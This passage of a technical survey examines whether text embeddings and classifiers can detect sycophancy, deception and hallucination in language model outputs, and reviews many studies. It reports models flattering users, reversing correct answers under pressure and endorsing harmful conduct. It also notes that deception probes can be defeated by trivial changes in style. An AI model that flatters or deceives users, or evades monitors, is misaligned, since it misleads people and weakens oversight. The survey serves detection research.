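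*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong et al., 2025) gives an arithmetic example in which the same text can have two labels. "I think 18 − 12 = 5" is sycophantic if the user has just claimed that the answer is 5, but an ordinary mistake if the user said 6. The paper also includes only problems that the model reliably solves when nobody suggests an answer. The text alone shows neither what the user said nor whether the model can solve the problem.

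*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) uses a looser definition of sycophancy, which includes validating a user's opinion "regardless of accuracy", and detects it by matching keywords. "I agree with you" is then enough to label an answer sycophantic, and an embedding of the answer might predict that label well. But the rule measures agreement, so it would also count agreeing with a user who thinks the Earth is round.

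The second premise is true, but answers often repeat much of what the user wrote. "Amoxicillin is a smart choice for this cold" mentions both the drug and the illness, so a reader who knows some medicine can tell that the advice is bad. The reader still can't tell whether the user wanted to hear it. If the user had asked a neutral question, the answer would be wrong but not sycophantic. An auditor who only wants to find bad advice may not need to distinguish the two cases.

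A classifier's minimum error depends on how often the third premise applies. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are bare approvals like "Yes, your plan is sound," and half of those approve bad plans. The classifier will then be wrong about at least 15% of all answers, even if it makes no other mistakes. If bare approvals make up only 2% of answers, the minimum error is 1%.

### Which kinds of sycophancy show in the text

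Vennemeyer and colleagues separate sycophantic praise from sycophantic agreement. Li, Barry and colleagues add cases where a model accepts a flawed assumption or changes its position under pressure. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) study approval of the user's conduct, which they call social sycophancy. The table gives an invented answer for each kind.

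| Kind | Invented answer | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | "What a brilliant question!" | Whether the question deserved it |
| Reversal | "You're right, I apologize. Amoxicillin does help with colds." | Whether the user gave a good reason |
| Agreement | "Yes, amoxicillin will clear your cold." | Whether the user already believed it |
| Accepted assumption | "Take one capsule every eight hours with food." | That the user only has a cold |
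| Approval of conduct | "You did what was right for you." | What the user did |

Praise is the easiest form of sycophancy to detect. Vennemeyer and colleagues trained RoBERTa to classify completions of "you are ..." as negative, neutral or positive, and it classified 97.9% of 950 held-out examples correctly. These were short phrases, so praise in a long answer would be harder to detect. The classifier also can't determine whether praise is deserved. The praise in their data never is, because the user is a mathematics professor asking for simple arithmetic like 18 − 12. They note that the same praise might be genuine if the user were five years old.

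Reversals can also be clearly detectable. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, created conversations in which a user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, and the assistant corrects or challenges it. The user then pushes back with a phrase such as "That's not correct," and the model under study writes the next reply. GPT-5 labeled each conversation, and a person agreed with 88 of 100 sampled labels. The team balanced the average length of sycophantic and non-sycophantic conversations.

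As a control, they trained a classifier on word frequencies in the replies. It didn't use the rest of the conversation.

| Model | AUC, false claims | AUC, opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.84 |

A typical sycophantic reply begins "You are absolutely right to challenge me! My apologies," while a typical reply from the other group begins "Okay, I understand you disagree." The wording is so distinctive that an embedding might also do well, though the team didn't test one.

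Two features of the data make the task easier than an audit. The team cut each reply off soon after the model stated its position, which removed text that could dilute the signal. More importantly, the user never offers a good reason to change position, so every "you're right" is sycophantic, whereas real users often catch real mistakes. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls a change from a correct answer to an incorrect one "regressive" and the reverse "progressive". The words "You're right, I apologize" could introduce either kind of change.

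An answer that accepts a user's mistaken assumption may contain no sign of the mistake. The dosing instructions in the table, for example, would suit someone with a prescription for a bacterial infection. Readers can identify the problem only by checking the request, as with an omission in an evasive answer.

Tone may not be a reliable guide to the other kinds, either. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite neutral answers in three steps toward sycophancy and three steps away from it. A judge's sycophancy scores rose steeply across the seven levels, but politeness, hedging and sentiment changed only modestly. An embedding that captured only those three features would miss much of what the judge detected.

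When the text of an answer isn't enough to detect sycophancy, the model's internal activations may help. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) compared a probe on these activations with a text classifier. The probe scored about 15 points higher for a Llama model but about 9 points lower for Falcon-H1R.

### Embedding the prompt with the answer

Embedding the prompt and the answer as one text can let the vector reflect the user's plan, but it also adds more information about the topic. With mean pooling, a long prompt can outweigh a short answer, so "Yes, your plan is sound" and "No, your plan is dangerous" could produce almost the same vector when they follow the same long description of a cough. Last-token pooling may give the answer more influence because it comes at the end.

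Another option is to embed the prompt and the answer separately and concatenate the two vectors. This preserves information about the answer, but a linear probe may still fail because sycophancy depends on how several properties combine.

Suppose three numbers describe a conversation about a yes-or-no question. Let u be 1 if the user believes the answer is yes and −1 if the user believes it is no. Let a record the model's answer in the same way, and let t record the correct answer. Leaving aside honest mistakes, the model is sycophantic when u and a match but t differs, which happens at (1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). A linear probe computes

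score = w₁u + w₂a + w₃t + b

and flags positive scores. The scores for the two sycophantic cases add up to 2b because everything else cancels, so b must be positive if the probe flags both. But the scores for (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1), where the model agrees with a user who is right, also add up to 2b. For the probe to clear both of those, b must be negative. No set of weights can get all four cases right, even though the probe has the user's view, the model's view and the truth.

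A probe trained on a single claim wouldn't reveal this problem. If every conversation is about whether amoxicillin cures colds, the correct answer is always no, so the probe only has to detect when the user and the model both say yes. On a new claim where the correct answer is yes, the same probe would flag honest agreement and miss a model that agrees with a user who wrongly says no.

An embedder that reads the prompt and answer together could in principle encode this relationship in the vector, but it would have to identify the user's view, compare it with the answer and determine whether the answer is right. Training on search queries and paraphrases does little to reward this. A nonlinear classifier could combine the properties instead, but it would need labeled examples from many topics, and the embeddings would still have to contain information about what is true.

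Including the prompt also creates the same shortcut here as it does for refusals. In the data from Baez and colleagues, excluding unclear cases, Gemma gave in to 74% of users who made false claims but only 26% of users who stated opinions. If an analyst combined the two sets, a classifier could label 74% of answers correctly just by recognizing the kind of prompt, compared with 53% by always guessing "sycophantic". Using one sycophantic and one non-sycophantic answer per prompt would remove this shortcut.

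### Asking under opposite opinions

Researchers can also ask the same question twice, changing only the user's stated opinion. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used this method to test models' feedback on arguments, poems and mathematics. In some prompts the user gave no preference, and in others the user said whether they liked the text. The researchers measured how often the feedback was more positive than the feedback on the neutral prompt. The text under review stayed the same, so any consistent difference had to come from the user's stated preference.

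This removes most of the topic from the comparison, but the embedder then has to detect polarity (whether an answer is for or against something). Suppose one model follows the user and another always prefers books.

| User's opinion | Model that follows the user | Model that prefers books |
|---|---|---|
| "Books are better than movies." | "Yes, books are better." | "Yes, books are better." |
| "Movies are better than books." | "Yes, movies are better." | "No, books are better." |

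Each model's two answers differ by one word. If the embedder gives more weight to "yes" and "no" than to the verdict, the model that follows the user looks consistent and the other looks inconsistent. To avoid this, the embedder has to represent the verdict on books and movies instead of the reaction to the user. General-purpose embedders are unreliable at this, as MPNet's scores for the global warming sentences showed. Embedders trained on opposing arguments should do better.

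*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) shows why a test for sycophancy needs both opinions. Buchan gave Llama 3 8B opposite statements on each of 25 topics and asked whether it agreed, with 20 trials per statement. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies and rejected the opposite claim about as often, so it seems to have had a stable preference. If Buchan had tested only the first statement, the model's agreement would have looked like sycophancy.

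On seven topics, including cats versus dogs and tea versus coffee, the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time. Its average agreement was 93% on these topics and 96% on a comparison set of true statements, such as that the Earth is round. The agreement rate for one side is therefore almost useless for detecting sycophancy.

Buchan then tried to reduce sycophancy by shifting the model's hidden states toward disagreement, using the difference between the average states for agreement and disagreement. Agreement on the sycophantic topics fell by 89%, but agreement with the true statements also fell, by 14%. An analyst who subtracted the average embedding of disagreeing answers from that of agreeing ones could similarly end up with a direction for agreement in general rather than sycophancy.

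The study covers one small model, and its main prompt asked for a friend's "genuine opinion, not a balanced analysis," which may have encouraged agreement. Prompt wording also affects results in other paired tests. *SWAY* (2026) compares answers under opposing suggestions, and one Claude Opus model's sycophancy score on personal disputes ranged from 0.003 to 0.505 depending on the suggestion's phrasing and strength.

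If the prompt asks for a yes or no, an embedding may be unnecessary. Buchan read the answers with simple text-matching rules, which agreed with human judgment on 95–96% of a sample of 100. Embeddings could be more useful for open-ended feedback, where the verdict may have no fixed wording.

Paired tests measure a model's tendency to follow the user, so they can't show whether a particular answer in a log of ordinary conversations is sycophantic. They can also miss a model that always takes the user's side. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who says, "I think I did something wrong," and is told, "You did what's right for you." The model would presumably also approve of a user who felt no guilt, so its verdict would be the same both times and a paired test would detect no sycophancy.

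### Sorting questions by topic and answers with a judge

Cheng and colleagues studied how often 11 language models endorse what users have done or plan to do. One of their three datasets contained 3,027 requests for personal advice. To select these, they embedded a larger set of questions with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, clustered the vectors, and kept the clusters of subjective questions with no factual answer. General-purpose embeddings work well for selecting questions this way.

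To measure sycophancy, GPT-4o read each prompt and response and judged whether the response endorsed the user's actions. It agreed well with people on explicit endorsement and explicit disapproval, but not on whether a response was implicitly endorsing or neutral. The main results therefore leave out responses in those last two groups. This left only 885 of the 3,027 advice responses for the typical model, so the main results capture little of the subtler sycophancy.

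The second dataset contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were wrong in a personal conflict. The community had blamed the poster in all of them. The third had 6,560 statements about possibly harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. In the version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* under the same title, the models sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit cases and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions. On the advice questions, the models' endorsement rate was 48% higher than the human rate of 39%. This probably means 48 percentage points, because the paper's chart shows it as a difference from the human baseline.

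They also ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test how sycophantic answers affect users. In one, participants imagined being at fault in a dispute and read an answer that either took their side or didn't. The researchers separately varied whether the answer's tone was warm or machine-like. Answers that took the participants' side made them more convinced they were right and less willing to apologize or make amends. Tone had no significant effect on either outcome. If an embedder groups these answers by warmth, it will mix the harmful ones with the others.

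In the 2025 version, Cheng and colleagues report that sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's perspective, which an embedding might also detect. This exploratory finding concerns interpersonal disputes, so it wouldn't help detect sycophancy in an answer to a question about amoxicillin.

### The missing direct test

There appears to be no sound test of whether a general-purpose embedder can separate sycophantic answers from other answers to the same questions. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) measured semantic similarity in conversations where users pressed models to change their answers, and found no significant differences between models. That result doesn't show whether similarity differs between sycophantic and accurate answers.

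*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) studies the written reasoning of models that process both images and text. It embeds each sentence of the reasoning with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and compares it with example phrases from several categories of hedging. A piece of reasoning matches a category if the similarity of its closest sentence exceeds a threshold. The paper defines "lift" as the share of sycophantic reasoning that matches a category minus the share of non-sycophantic reasoning that does.

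A positive lift shows that a kind of phrase is more common in sycophantic reasoning, but it doesn't mean the phrase is a good detector. If it matches 40% of sycophantic texts and 25% of the others, the lift is 15 points, but a detector based on it would miss 60% of the sycophantic texts. Longer texts also have more chances to match. If each sentence has an independent 1% chance of exceeding the threshold by accident, a text of 20 sentences has an 18% chance of matching and a text of 60 sentences has a 45% chance.

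A better test could start with the conversations from Baez and colleagues. Researchers could embed the replies and compare a probe with the existing word-frequency classifier. They could then add an equal number of conversations in which the assistant's first answer is wrong and the user is right to object. Apologies and "you're right" would appear in both groups, so a probe would have to rely on some other sign of sycophancy.

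## Deceptive and false answers

An answer can be false or deceptive without being both. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot answers questions from a leaflet that lists doses and contains one misprint. The table lists three faults an answer can have, each with an invented example that has only that fault.

| Fault | What it depends on | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| False | The world | "Give the children's syrup every two hours," which repeats the misprint |
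| Unsupported | The source | "Amoxicillin is a type of penicillin," which is true but not in the leaflet |
| Deceptive | What the system represents as true | "Take amoxicillin every eight hours," which is correct, from a system that represents it as wrong and aims to mislead |

Real answers often have more than one of these faults. "Amoxicillin shortens a cold by about two days" is false, and it is also unsupported if the leaflet doesn't mention colds. Researchers use "hallucination" for both false and unsupported answers, so two studies of hallucination may measure different things.

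Deception is the hardest of the three to establish, because we can't look up what a system represents as true. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) infers deception from inconsistency between a model's answers to an initial question and a follow-up. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) warns that a misleading output isn't enough to show that a system is deceptive. Its example is a system that produces a single statement, written in advance by a person. The statement may mislead readers, but the deception comes from the person who wrote it, not from any aim of the system.

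### Distance from a source

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up relevant documents and then writes an answer based on them. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tested whether an answer's similarity to those documents can show that it is unsupported. He used three scores, each of which should be higher for unsupported answers:

- The embedding score is 1 minus the highest cosine similarity between the answer and any of the documents.
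- The entailment score comes from a model that estimates how likely a document is to imply each sentence of the answer. The score is 1 minus the estimate for the least supported sentence.
- The token score is the share of the answer's content words that have no similar word in the documents.

The main results use the average of the three. Sinha set a threshold for this average using conformal prediction, which requires a set of answers already known to be hallucinations. For example, with 99 such answers and a target of catching 95% of hallucinations, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. The detector flags every new answer that scores at least that high, and it should catch about 95% of new hallucinations if they resemble the old ones.

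This procedure doesn't limit the false positive rate, which is the share of supported answers that the detector flags by mistake. That rate is the important figure, because a detector that flagged every answer would catch every hallucination and still be useless.

| Dataset | Hallucinations | Share caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped in from other questions | 95.8% | 0% |
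| HaluEval | Written by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Written by six models | 94.5% | 88% |
| WikiBio | Biographies written by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |

The last two rates are rough. The RAGTruth rate comes from only 65 supported answers, and its 95% confidence interval is 77% to 95%. About 92% of the 238 WikiBio texts contained hallucinations, so around 19 had none.

Swapped answers are easy to detect because they respond to a different question. Suppose a document states that adults take amoxicillin three times a day. A swapped answer might be "The vaccine takes two weeks to work," which has little to do with the document. A subtler hallucination would be "Adults take amoxicillin twice a day." It has the same subject and nearly the same words, so its embedding is close to the document's, much as the near-copies in Adeola's test stayed close to the originals.

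Swapped answers had an average score of 0.49 and supported ones 0.11, and the two groups' scores did not overlap. On HaluEval, hallucinations averaged 0.33 and supported answers 0.30, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.12. Catching 95% of the hallucinations required lowering the threshold to 0.06, about two standard deviations below both averages, so the detector flagged nearly every answer.

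### How fundamental is the limit?

Sinha's evidence supports a narrower claim than his conclusion that the failure is "a fundamental property of semantic similarity measures" when applied to the outputs of models trained on human feedback. He tested embeddings by themselves only on HaluEval, where both a small embedder and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large had false positive rates of 100%. The figures for RAGTruth and WikiBio come from the combined score.

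More importantly, all the embedding tests use a single number, the similarity between an answer and its source. They show that a supported answer isn't reliably closer to its source than an unsupported one, but not whether a probe trained on the full vectors could tell the two apart. Such a probe would need both texts, and it could have the same difficulty as with sycophancy, where the label depends on how several properties combine.

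Compressing texts into vectors also can't be the whole explanation, because a reranker that read the document and the answer together still had a false positive rate of 99%. An ensemble of entailment models lowered the rate to 57% while catching 93% of the hallucinations. That is still too many false alarms for most uses, but the improvement suggests a range of performance rather than a sharp divide between similarity and reasoning.

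Sinha contrasts these results with those of a language-model judge, which caught 67% of the hallucinations on HaluEval and wrongly flagged only 7% of supported answers. That 7% can't be fairly compared with the embeddings' 100%, because the two methods caught different shares of the hallucinations. Sinha estimates that his method would wrongly flag about 78% of supported answers if it also caught 67% of the hallucinations. The remaining 71-point gap is good evidence that the judge used information the similarity scores missed.

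The 78% figure is worse than chance, since a detector that flagged answers at random and caught 67% of hallucinations would also flag 67% of supported answers. Many hallucinations in this dataset must therefore have been closer to the source than supported answers were, even though the reported averages put hallucinations slightly farther away. If that pattern is real, a classifier trained on labels could make some use of it by reversing the rule.

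The study is a preprint by a single author, and it contains several inconsistencies:

- The abstract calls the judge GPT-4, but the methods section identifies it as GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model.
- The judge's false positive rate is 7% in the main text and 11% in an appendix.
- The conclusion puts the false positive rate on real hallucinations above 90% at every threshold, which contradicts the estimate of 78%.
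- The text describes WikiBio's scores as reversed compared with HaluEval's, but hallucinations had the higher average on both.

Sinha also predicts that hallucinations will become harder to detect as models improve. He read 30 examples from each of two datasets and found that GPT-3 mostly invented biographical facts, while ChatGPT mostly made subtle changes. But the models were doing different tasks, which could explain the difference. A better test would give an older and a newer model the same documents and questions.

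### Distance from other answers

In *Hallucination Detection*, Ricco, Cima and Di Pietro (2025) used distances between embeddings to classify answers as hallucinated or correct, and reached an accuracy of 66%. Their method compares an answer with other answers that already have labels, not with a source.

The researchers had GPT-4 write 64 questions about events between September 2022 and September 2023. Llama 2's main training data ended in September 2022 and Llama 3's in December 2023. They asked both models each question several times, then labeled all of Llama 2's answers hallucinated and all of Llama 3's correct.

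Next, they extracted between one and ten keywords from each answer and turned them into a BERT embedding. They measured the distances among the hallucinated answers and, separately, among the correct ones to find the typical pattern of distances for each group. To classify a new answer, they measured its distance to every labeled answer and chose the group whose pattern fit better.

The main problem is that the labels match the models exactly. A detector could score well by recognizing Llama 2's habits, without any information about which answers were true. Ricco and colleagues observe that answers from the same model tend to be closer together.

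They didn't check the labels, and they acknowledge that some of Llama 3's answers may be wrong. Some of Llama 2's answers may be right, since questions such as "What were the top trends in entertainment between September 2022 and September 2023?" have many acceptable answers.

The accuracy figure is also optimistic because it comes from the best of many settings, which used a single keyword per answer. The other settings in the same table scored between 47% and 63%. The test and training answers responded to the same 64 questions, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on new topics.

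Ricco and colleagues stress that the difference between the two groups' distances is statistically significant. But their largest training set has 1,024 answers per group, which gives 523,776 pairs in each. With that many distances, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. The pairs also aren't independent, because each answer appears in 1,023 of them.

The 66% figure doesn't contradict Sinha's result, because his detector used distance from a source to identify unsupported answers, while this one used distance from two models' other answers to identify supposedly false ones. A sounder experiment would use answers from one model, have people check them, and test the detector on new questions.

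### When people argue against their own beliefs

Neither study addresses deception, since the labels don't reflect what the model represented as true. Researchers studying people can at least ask them what they believe. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) collected German and English texts in which honesty and factual accuracy vary separately.

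For the English texts, each participant saw five pairs of opposing statements, such as "Camels store fat in their humps" and "Camels store water in their humps." They picked the statement they believed most strongly, confirmed their choice and explained it. They then wrote one argument for that statement and one for its opposite, in random order. The team promised a bonus for convincing arguments and told participants that their texts would appear in a public forum.

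An argument counts as deceptive if it contradicts what the participant believes. One participant sincerely argued that camel humps store fat, while another argued the same thing but believed they store water. Both texts are factually correct, but only the second is deceptive. Other participants argued that humps store water, some sincerely and some not.

The resulting 804 texts are close to the topic-matched pairs that a fair test needs, because each author wrote one honest and one deceptive text on the same subject. Velutharambath and colleagues also tested their classifiers on topics absent from the training data. For comparison, they ran the same classifiers on several older collections, including DEC_OP, in which people argued for or against their own opinions on issues such as euthanasia. The table gives accuracy in percent.

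| Method | Belief-based texts | DEC_OP |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 51 | 53 |
| Logistic regression on linguistic features | 50 | 74 |
| RoBERTa, trained for the task | 53 | 78 |
| Mistral 7B, simple prompt | 51 | 62 |
| GPT-4o-mini, simple prompt | 47 | 51 |

On the belief-based texts, no method did meaningfully better than guessing. The test set had only 150 texts, so a weak signal could have gone unnoticed. But the trained classifiers still averaged between 48% and 52% accuracy in ten-fold cross-validation on the remaining 654 texts.

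The study didn't train a classifier on general-purpose embeddings. RoBERTa's failure makes it less likely that such a classifier would succeed, since a probe can't adapt the embedder to the task. But a few hundred texts may have been too few to train RoBERTa well.

In one prompting experiment, the team gave GPT-4o-mini two honest and two deceptive texts as examples, chosen either at random or by their embeddings' similarity to the text it had to classify. On DEC_OP, similar examples raised accuracy from 67% to 76%. On the belief-based texts, accuracy went from 45% to 49%, which is still no better than guessing.

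Velutharambath and colleagues also examined dozens of cues that psychologists have linked to lying, such as fewer details and fewer first-person pronouns. None correlated significantly with deception in the belief-based texts. Some did in other datasets, but the correlations were weak and varied from one dataset to another. The correlation between using "I" and telling the truth was 0.30 in DEC_OP, 0.12 in a dataset about people's plans for the week, and −0.04 in the English belief-based texts.

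They suspect that earlier successes came mostly from quirks in how researchers collected the data. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it. RoBERTa's 78% on DEC_OP held up on unfamiliar topics, so it may have learned something real about how people defend moral views they don't share. Training a classifier on DEC_OP and testing it on another collection of insincere opinions would help distinguish between these explanations.

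The question in the title is also broader than the data. All the belief-based texts are persuasive arguments written with little at stake. Persuasion may hide insincerity because honest and dishonest writers use the same techniques. Velutharambath and colleagues note that lies told under pressure could leave clearer traces.

### From human authors to language models

According to the psychological theories behind these cues, lying takes extra mental effort and causes discomfort, which leads people to write shorter, vaguer sentences. These theories don't apply easily to language models, because there is little reason to expect the same causes in a model. Its deceptive answers might share other features, or none.

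The problem with labels still applies here, because a lie and an honest mistake can have the same wording. A test that compares only true answers with false ones can't show whether a detector responds to deception or just to factual errors. The test also needs honest mistakes and, ideally, true statements that the system internally represents as false.

Language-model judges tend to confuse deception with falsehood. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o-mini caught only 9% of the deceptive English test texts. To see why judges missed deception, Velutharambath and colleagues embedded the short reasons Mistral gave for its wrong verdicts and grouped them with k-means. For many of the missed texts, the reason was an honest tone or accurate facts, even though the prompt said that intention matters more than accuracy. These are older models, but larger ones from the same families did little better.

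Researchers can ask a language model the same question thousands of times, vary its reasons to deceive, and ask it for the correct answer in a neutral setting. The results can provide better labels for testing embeddings.

### Cues in deceptive model outputs

Several studies from 2026 found surface differences between deceptive and honest model outputs. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), two models wrote misinformation on request, as well as neutral texts on the same five topics. Vague phrases such as "many residents," "some experts" and "in recent months" appeared 0.90 to 1.68 times per paragraph in the misinformation and never in the neutral texts.

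*RogueAI* (2026) describes an Italian dialogue game in which one agent has a deceptive role and another has a truthful one. Over 415 sessions, the deceptive agent gave shorter answers and hedged more than the truthful agent. It also asked the player more questions, averaging 0.36 per turn compared with 0.12. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter model's deceptive responses averaged 242 tokens, compared with 291 for its truthful responses.

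An embedding could reflect vagueness, hedging or length, but these differences may come from the instructions rather than from deception. A model asked for misinformation may invent witnesses because it is imitating a news story. In the game, all of the deceptive agent's answers have the same label, even any that are true. Von Klinski and colleagues found this problem with lies told in the voice of a flat-earther.

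The third study partly avoids this problem, since 27–29% of its deceptive responses came from prompts that didn't explicitly ask for deception. But a language-model judge labeled the responses by comparing each one with a set of facts, so some "deceptive" responses may be honest mistakes.

The closest evidence for a direct comparison of embeddings and word counts on lies again comes from people. *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) uses personal statements, some of which have lies hidden among true details. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, was right 62% of the time with GPT embeddings and 55% with word counts (a "bag of words"). A version of Llama 3 trained for the task reached 64%. The embeddings seem to contain a weak signal beyond word choice, and the Llama model, which takes much more computation, did only slightly better. A linear probe might do worse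 than the random forest, which can combine features in ways a linear probe can't.

Word counts sometimes do much better. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), a logistic regression on word frequencies classified reviews as real or fake with an F1 score of 0.88, beating all four language models in the study. F1 balances missed fakes against false alarms. But one of the regression's cues was the word "Chicago," which would be little help with reviews of hotels in other cities. An embedding-based classifier trained on the same reviews could learn a similar shortcut, and it would be harder to notice because the individual numbers in an embedding aren't labeled with words.

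### Looking beyond the answer

According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), lie detectors often fail when researchers apply them to a different type of lie, particularly when nothing in the transcript reveals the lie. In those cases, a detector needs information from outside the transcript.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) recounts that Pacchiardi and colleagues detected lies from a model's answers to a fixed set of unrelated follow-up questions. This method works without access to the model's internals, but an auditor can't apply it to logs of finished conversations because the follow-up questions require a conversation that can continue.

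The other option is to examine the model's internal activations, which may contain information that its answer leaves out. Some papers also call these activations "embeddings." *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, for instance, reports that deceptive responses concentrate in particular "embedding clusters," but the vectors come from the layers of the model that gave the answers. The finding therefore doesn't show that a separate embedder, given only the text, would group those responses together.

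Activations aren't a guaranteed solution either. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports mixed results from comparing activation-based methods with monitors that read only text. Probes on activations did as well or better at several tasks, including detecting models that lie in response to unsafe requests, but methods that use model internals didn't help an automated auditing agent. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that trivial changes in style can defeat current deception probes.

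## Embeddings that take an instruction

If embeddings encode a behavior but cluster by topic, an analyst could try an instruction-conditioned embedding, which is computed from both the text and an instruction that specifies which aspect matters. For example, a flattering answer about taking amoxicillin for a cold should be close to other answers about colds when the instruction is "What is the answer about?", but close to flattering answers about taxes when it is "Does the answer flatter the user?"

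Researchers have tried to get this effect by training embedders on instructions, embedding the answer to a question about the text, transforming finished vectors, or changing how an embedder pools its tokens. Most of their tests use news articles, customer messages and library categories, so the evidence about safety behaviors is indirect.

### Training with written instructions

*One Embedder, Any Task* (Su, Shi and colleagues, 2022) introduces INSTRUCTOR, an embedder trained with a contrastive loss on texts joined to instructions that the researchers wrote for 330 tasks. On 70 test tasks, 66 of them new to the embedder, it scored 3.4% higher on average than the previous best results. This shows that one embedder can serve many tasks, but not that it follows its instructions, since the gain could come from the variety of the training tasks.

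Qwen3-Embedding, a current example, is trained on examples that each contain an instruction, a query, a relevant document and several irrelevant ones. Zhang and colleagues put the instruction in front of the query and leave the documents unchanged. This is convenient for search, because one set of stored vectors works with every instruction. But the instruction affects only the query's vector, so if flattery barely affects the vectors of stored outputs, a better instruction won't change that.

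To cluster outputs by a particular aspect, an analyst has to treat each output as a query, put the instruction in front of it and embed it again. Applying five instructions to a million outputs takes five million runs of the embedding model.

*FollowIR* (2024) tests whether search models follow detailed instructions, using instructions written for professional assessors of search systems. It finds that existing models mostly treat an instruction as a source of keywords and struggle with longer instructions. A model fine-tuned on its training data did significantly better. The benchmark's score runs from −100 to 100, and a model whose rankings don't respond to the instruction gets 0. On instruction-retrieval tasks scored this way, Zhang and colleagues report 5.1, 11.6 and 10.1 for their three Qwen3-Embedding models, from smallest to largest, and −2.7 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. Qwen3-Embedding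 does better than its competitors on these tasks but is still far from reliable. Sparacino and colleagues saw the same weakness in the largest version. When they asked it for evidence on one side of a claim, it often returned evidence for the other side.

### Embedding the answer to a question

*Answer is All You Need* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats the instruction as a question about the text and embeds the expected answer. The vectors for "I love cats" and "I love dogs" should be close when the question is "Do they love animals?", because both texts give the same answer, and further apart when it is "What animals do they love?", because the answers differ.

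InBedder is an embedder made by fine-tuning a language model on about 200,000 questions about paragraphs. Its developers chose questions whose answers can't be copied from the paragraph, and removed filler words such as "the" from the answers, which left about three words on average. To embed a text, they give the model the text and a question, then take the hidden state from which it would predict the first word of its answer, so the model doesn't have to write the answer out.

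Training on shorter answers improved clustering in a test that grouped New York Times articles by topic and by location. The version trained on trimmed answers scored 64.7 out of 100, compared with 52.7 for a version trained on the original answers. The score combines the V-measures for the two groupings.

They also built two tests of whether an embedder follows instructions at all. For IntentEmotion, GPT-4 rewrote bank customers' messages so that some shared an emotion and others shared a need. The embedder has to decide which of two messages is closer to a third, once when the instruction is about emotion and once when it is about need. The correct choice is reversed between the two questions. An embedder that ignores the instruction and picks the message with the same emotion in a share p of cases will be right p of the time on one question and 1 − p on the other. The score is the harmonic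 mean of the two rates:

2p(1 − p) / (p + 1 − p) = 2p(1 − p)

An embedder that ignores the instruction can score at most 50%. INSTRUCTOR scored 48.0%, while the largest InBedder model scored 89.7%.

In the other test, InstructSTSB, each pair of similar sentences comes with two questions, one with the same answer for both sentences and one with different answers. An embedder that ignores the questions gives the pair the same similarity both times, so its correlation with the correct labels is 0. InBedder's correlation was weak, at 0.22, and INSTRUCTOR's was −0.15.

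One of Peng and colleagues' clustering examples is closer to auditing. It uses 756 comments that people wrote about machine-generated text. GPT-4 labeled a third of the comments as being about structure, a third about accuracy and a third about missing main points. InBedder put 229 of the 252 comments about structure into one cluster, along with 16 others. It failed to separate the other two kinds, putting 148 comments about accuracy and 134 about missing points in the same cluster. The comments describe faults explicitly, so separating the faulty texts themselves would probably be harder.

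### Transforming finished vectors

INSTRUCTOR and InBedder both have to process every text again for each new instruction. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, avoid this by embedding the collection once and learning a transformation of the vectors for each instruction. Their method, GSTransform, works as follows:

1. Sample 3,000 texts and have GPT-4o-mini summarize each one in at most ten words, covering only what the instruction asks about.
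2. Embed the summaries with a general-purpose embedder and cluster them into 50 groups with k-means.
3. Have the language model name each group after seeing examples from inside and outside it.
4. Have the model assign each of the original 3,000 texts to one of the names.
5. Train a transformation that pulls the vectors of texts with the same name together and pushes the others apart.
6. Apply the transformation to every vector in the collection.

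In step 5, a pair of texts at distance D adds D² to the loss if they share a name and max(0, m − D)² if they don't. Here m is the target minimum distance between groups. With m set to 1, a pair 0.4 apart adds 0.16 if the names match and 0.36 if they differ. A second term raises the loss when the original vectors can't be reconstructed from the transformed ones.

The transformation is linear, which sets a limit on what it can do. Suppose it multiplies each vector x by a matrix W. A linear probe with weights w on the new vector computes

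w · (Wx) = (Wᵀw) · x

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the original vector. GSTransform can therefore make a property dominant only if a linear probe can already recover it from that vector.

Once the vectors existed, the method applied a new instruction to about 127,600 news texts in 77 seconds, compared with 16,206 seconds (four and a half hours) for the largest InBedder model.

Feng and colleagues also tested instructions that are closer to a safety behavior. One was about whether a sentence is toxic, and another was about whether a product review contains a counterfactual, such as "I'd have loved this kettle if it hadn't leaked" (an invented example). The table gives results for an embedder called UAE, with and without GSTransform, and for the two embedders that take instructions.

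| Method | News topic and location | Counterfactual or not | Toxic or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, no instruction | 52.7 | 1.6 | 55.2 |
| INSTRUCTOR | 53.9 | 1.5 | 53.8 |
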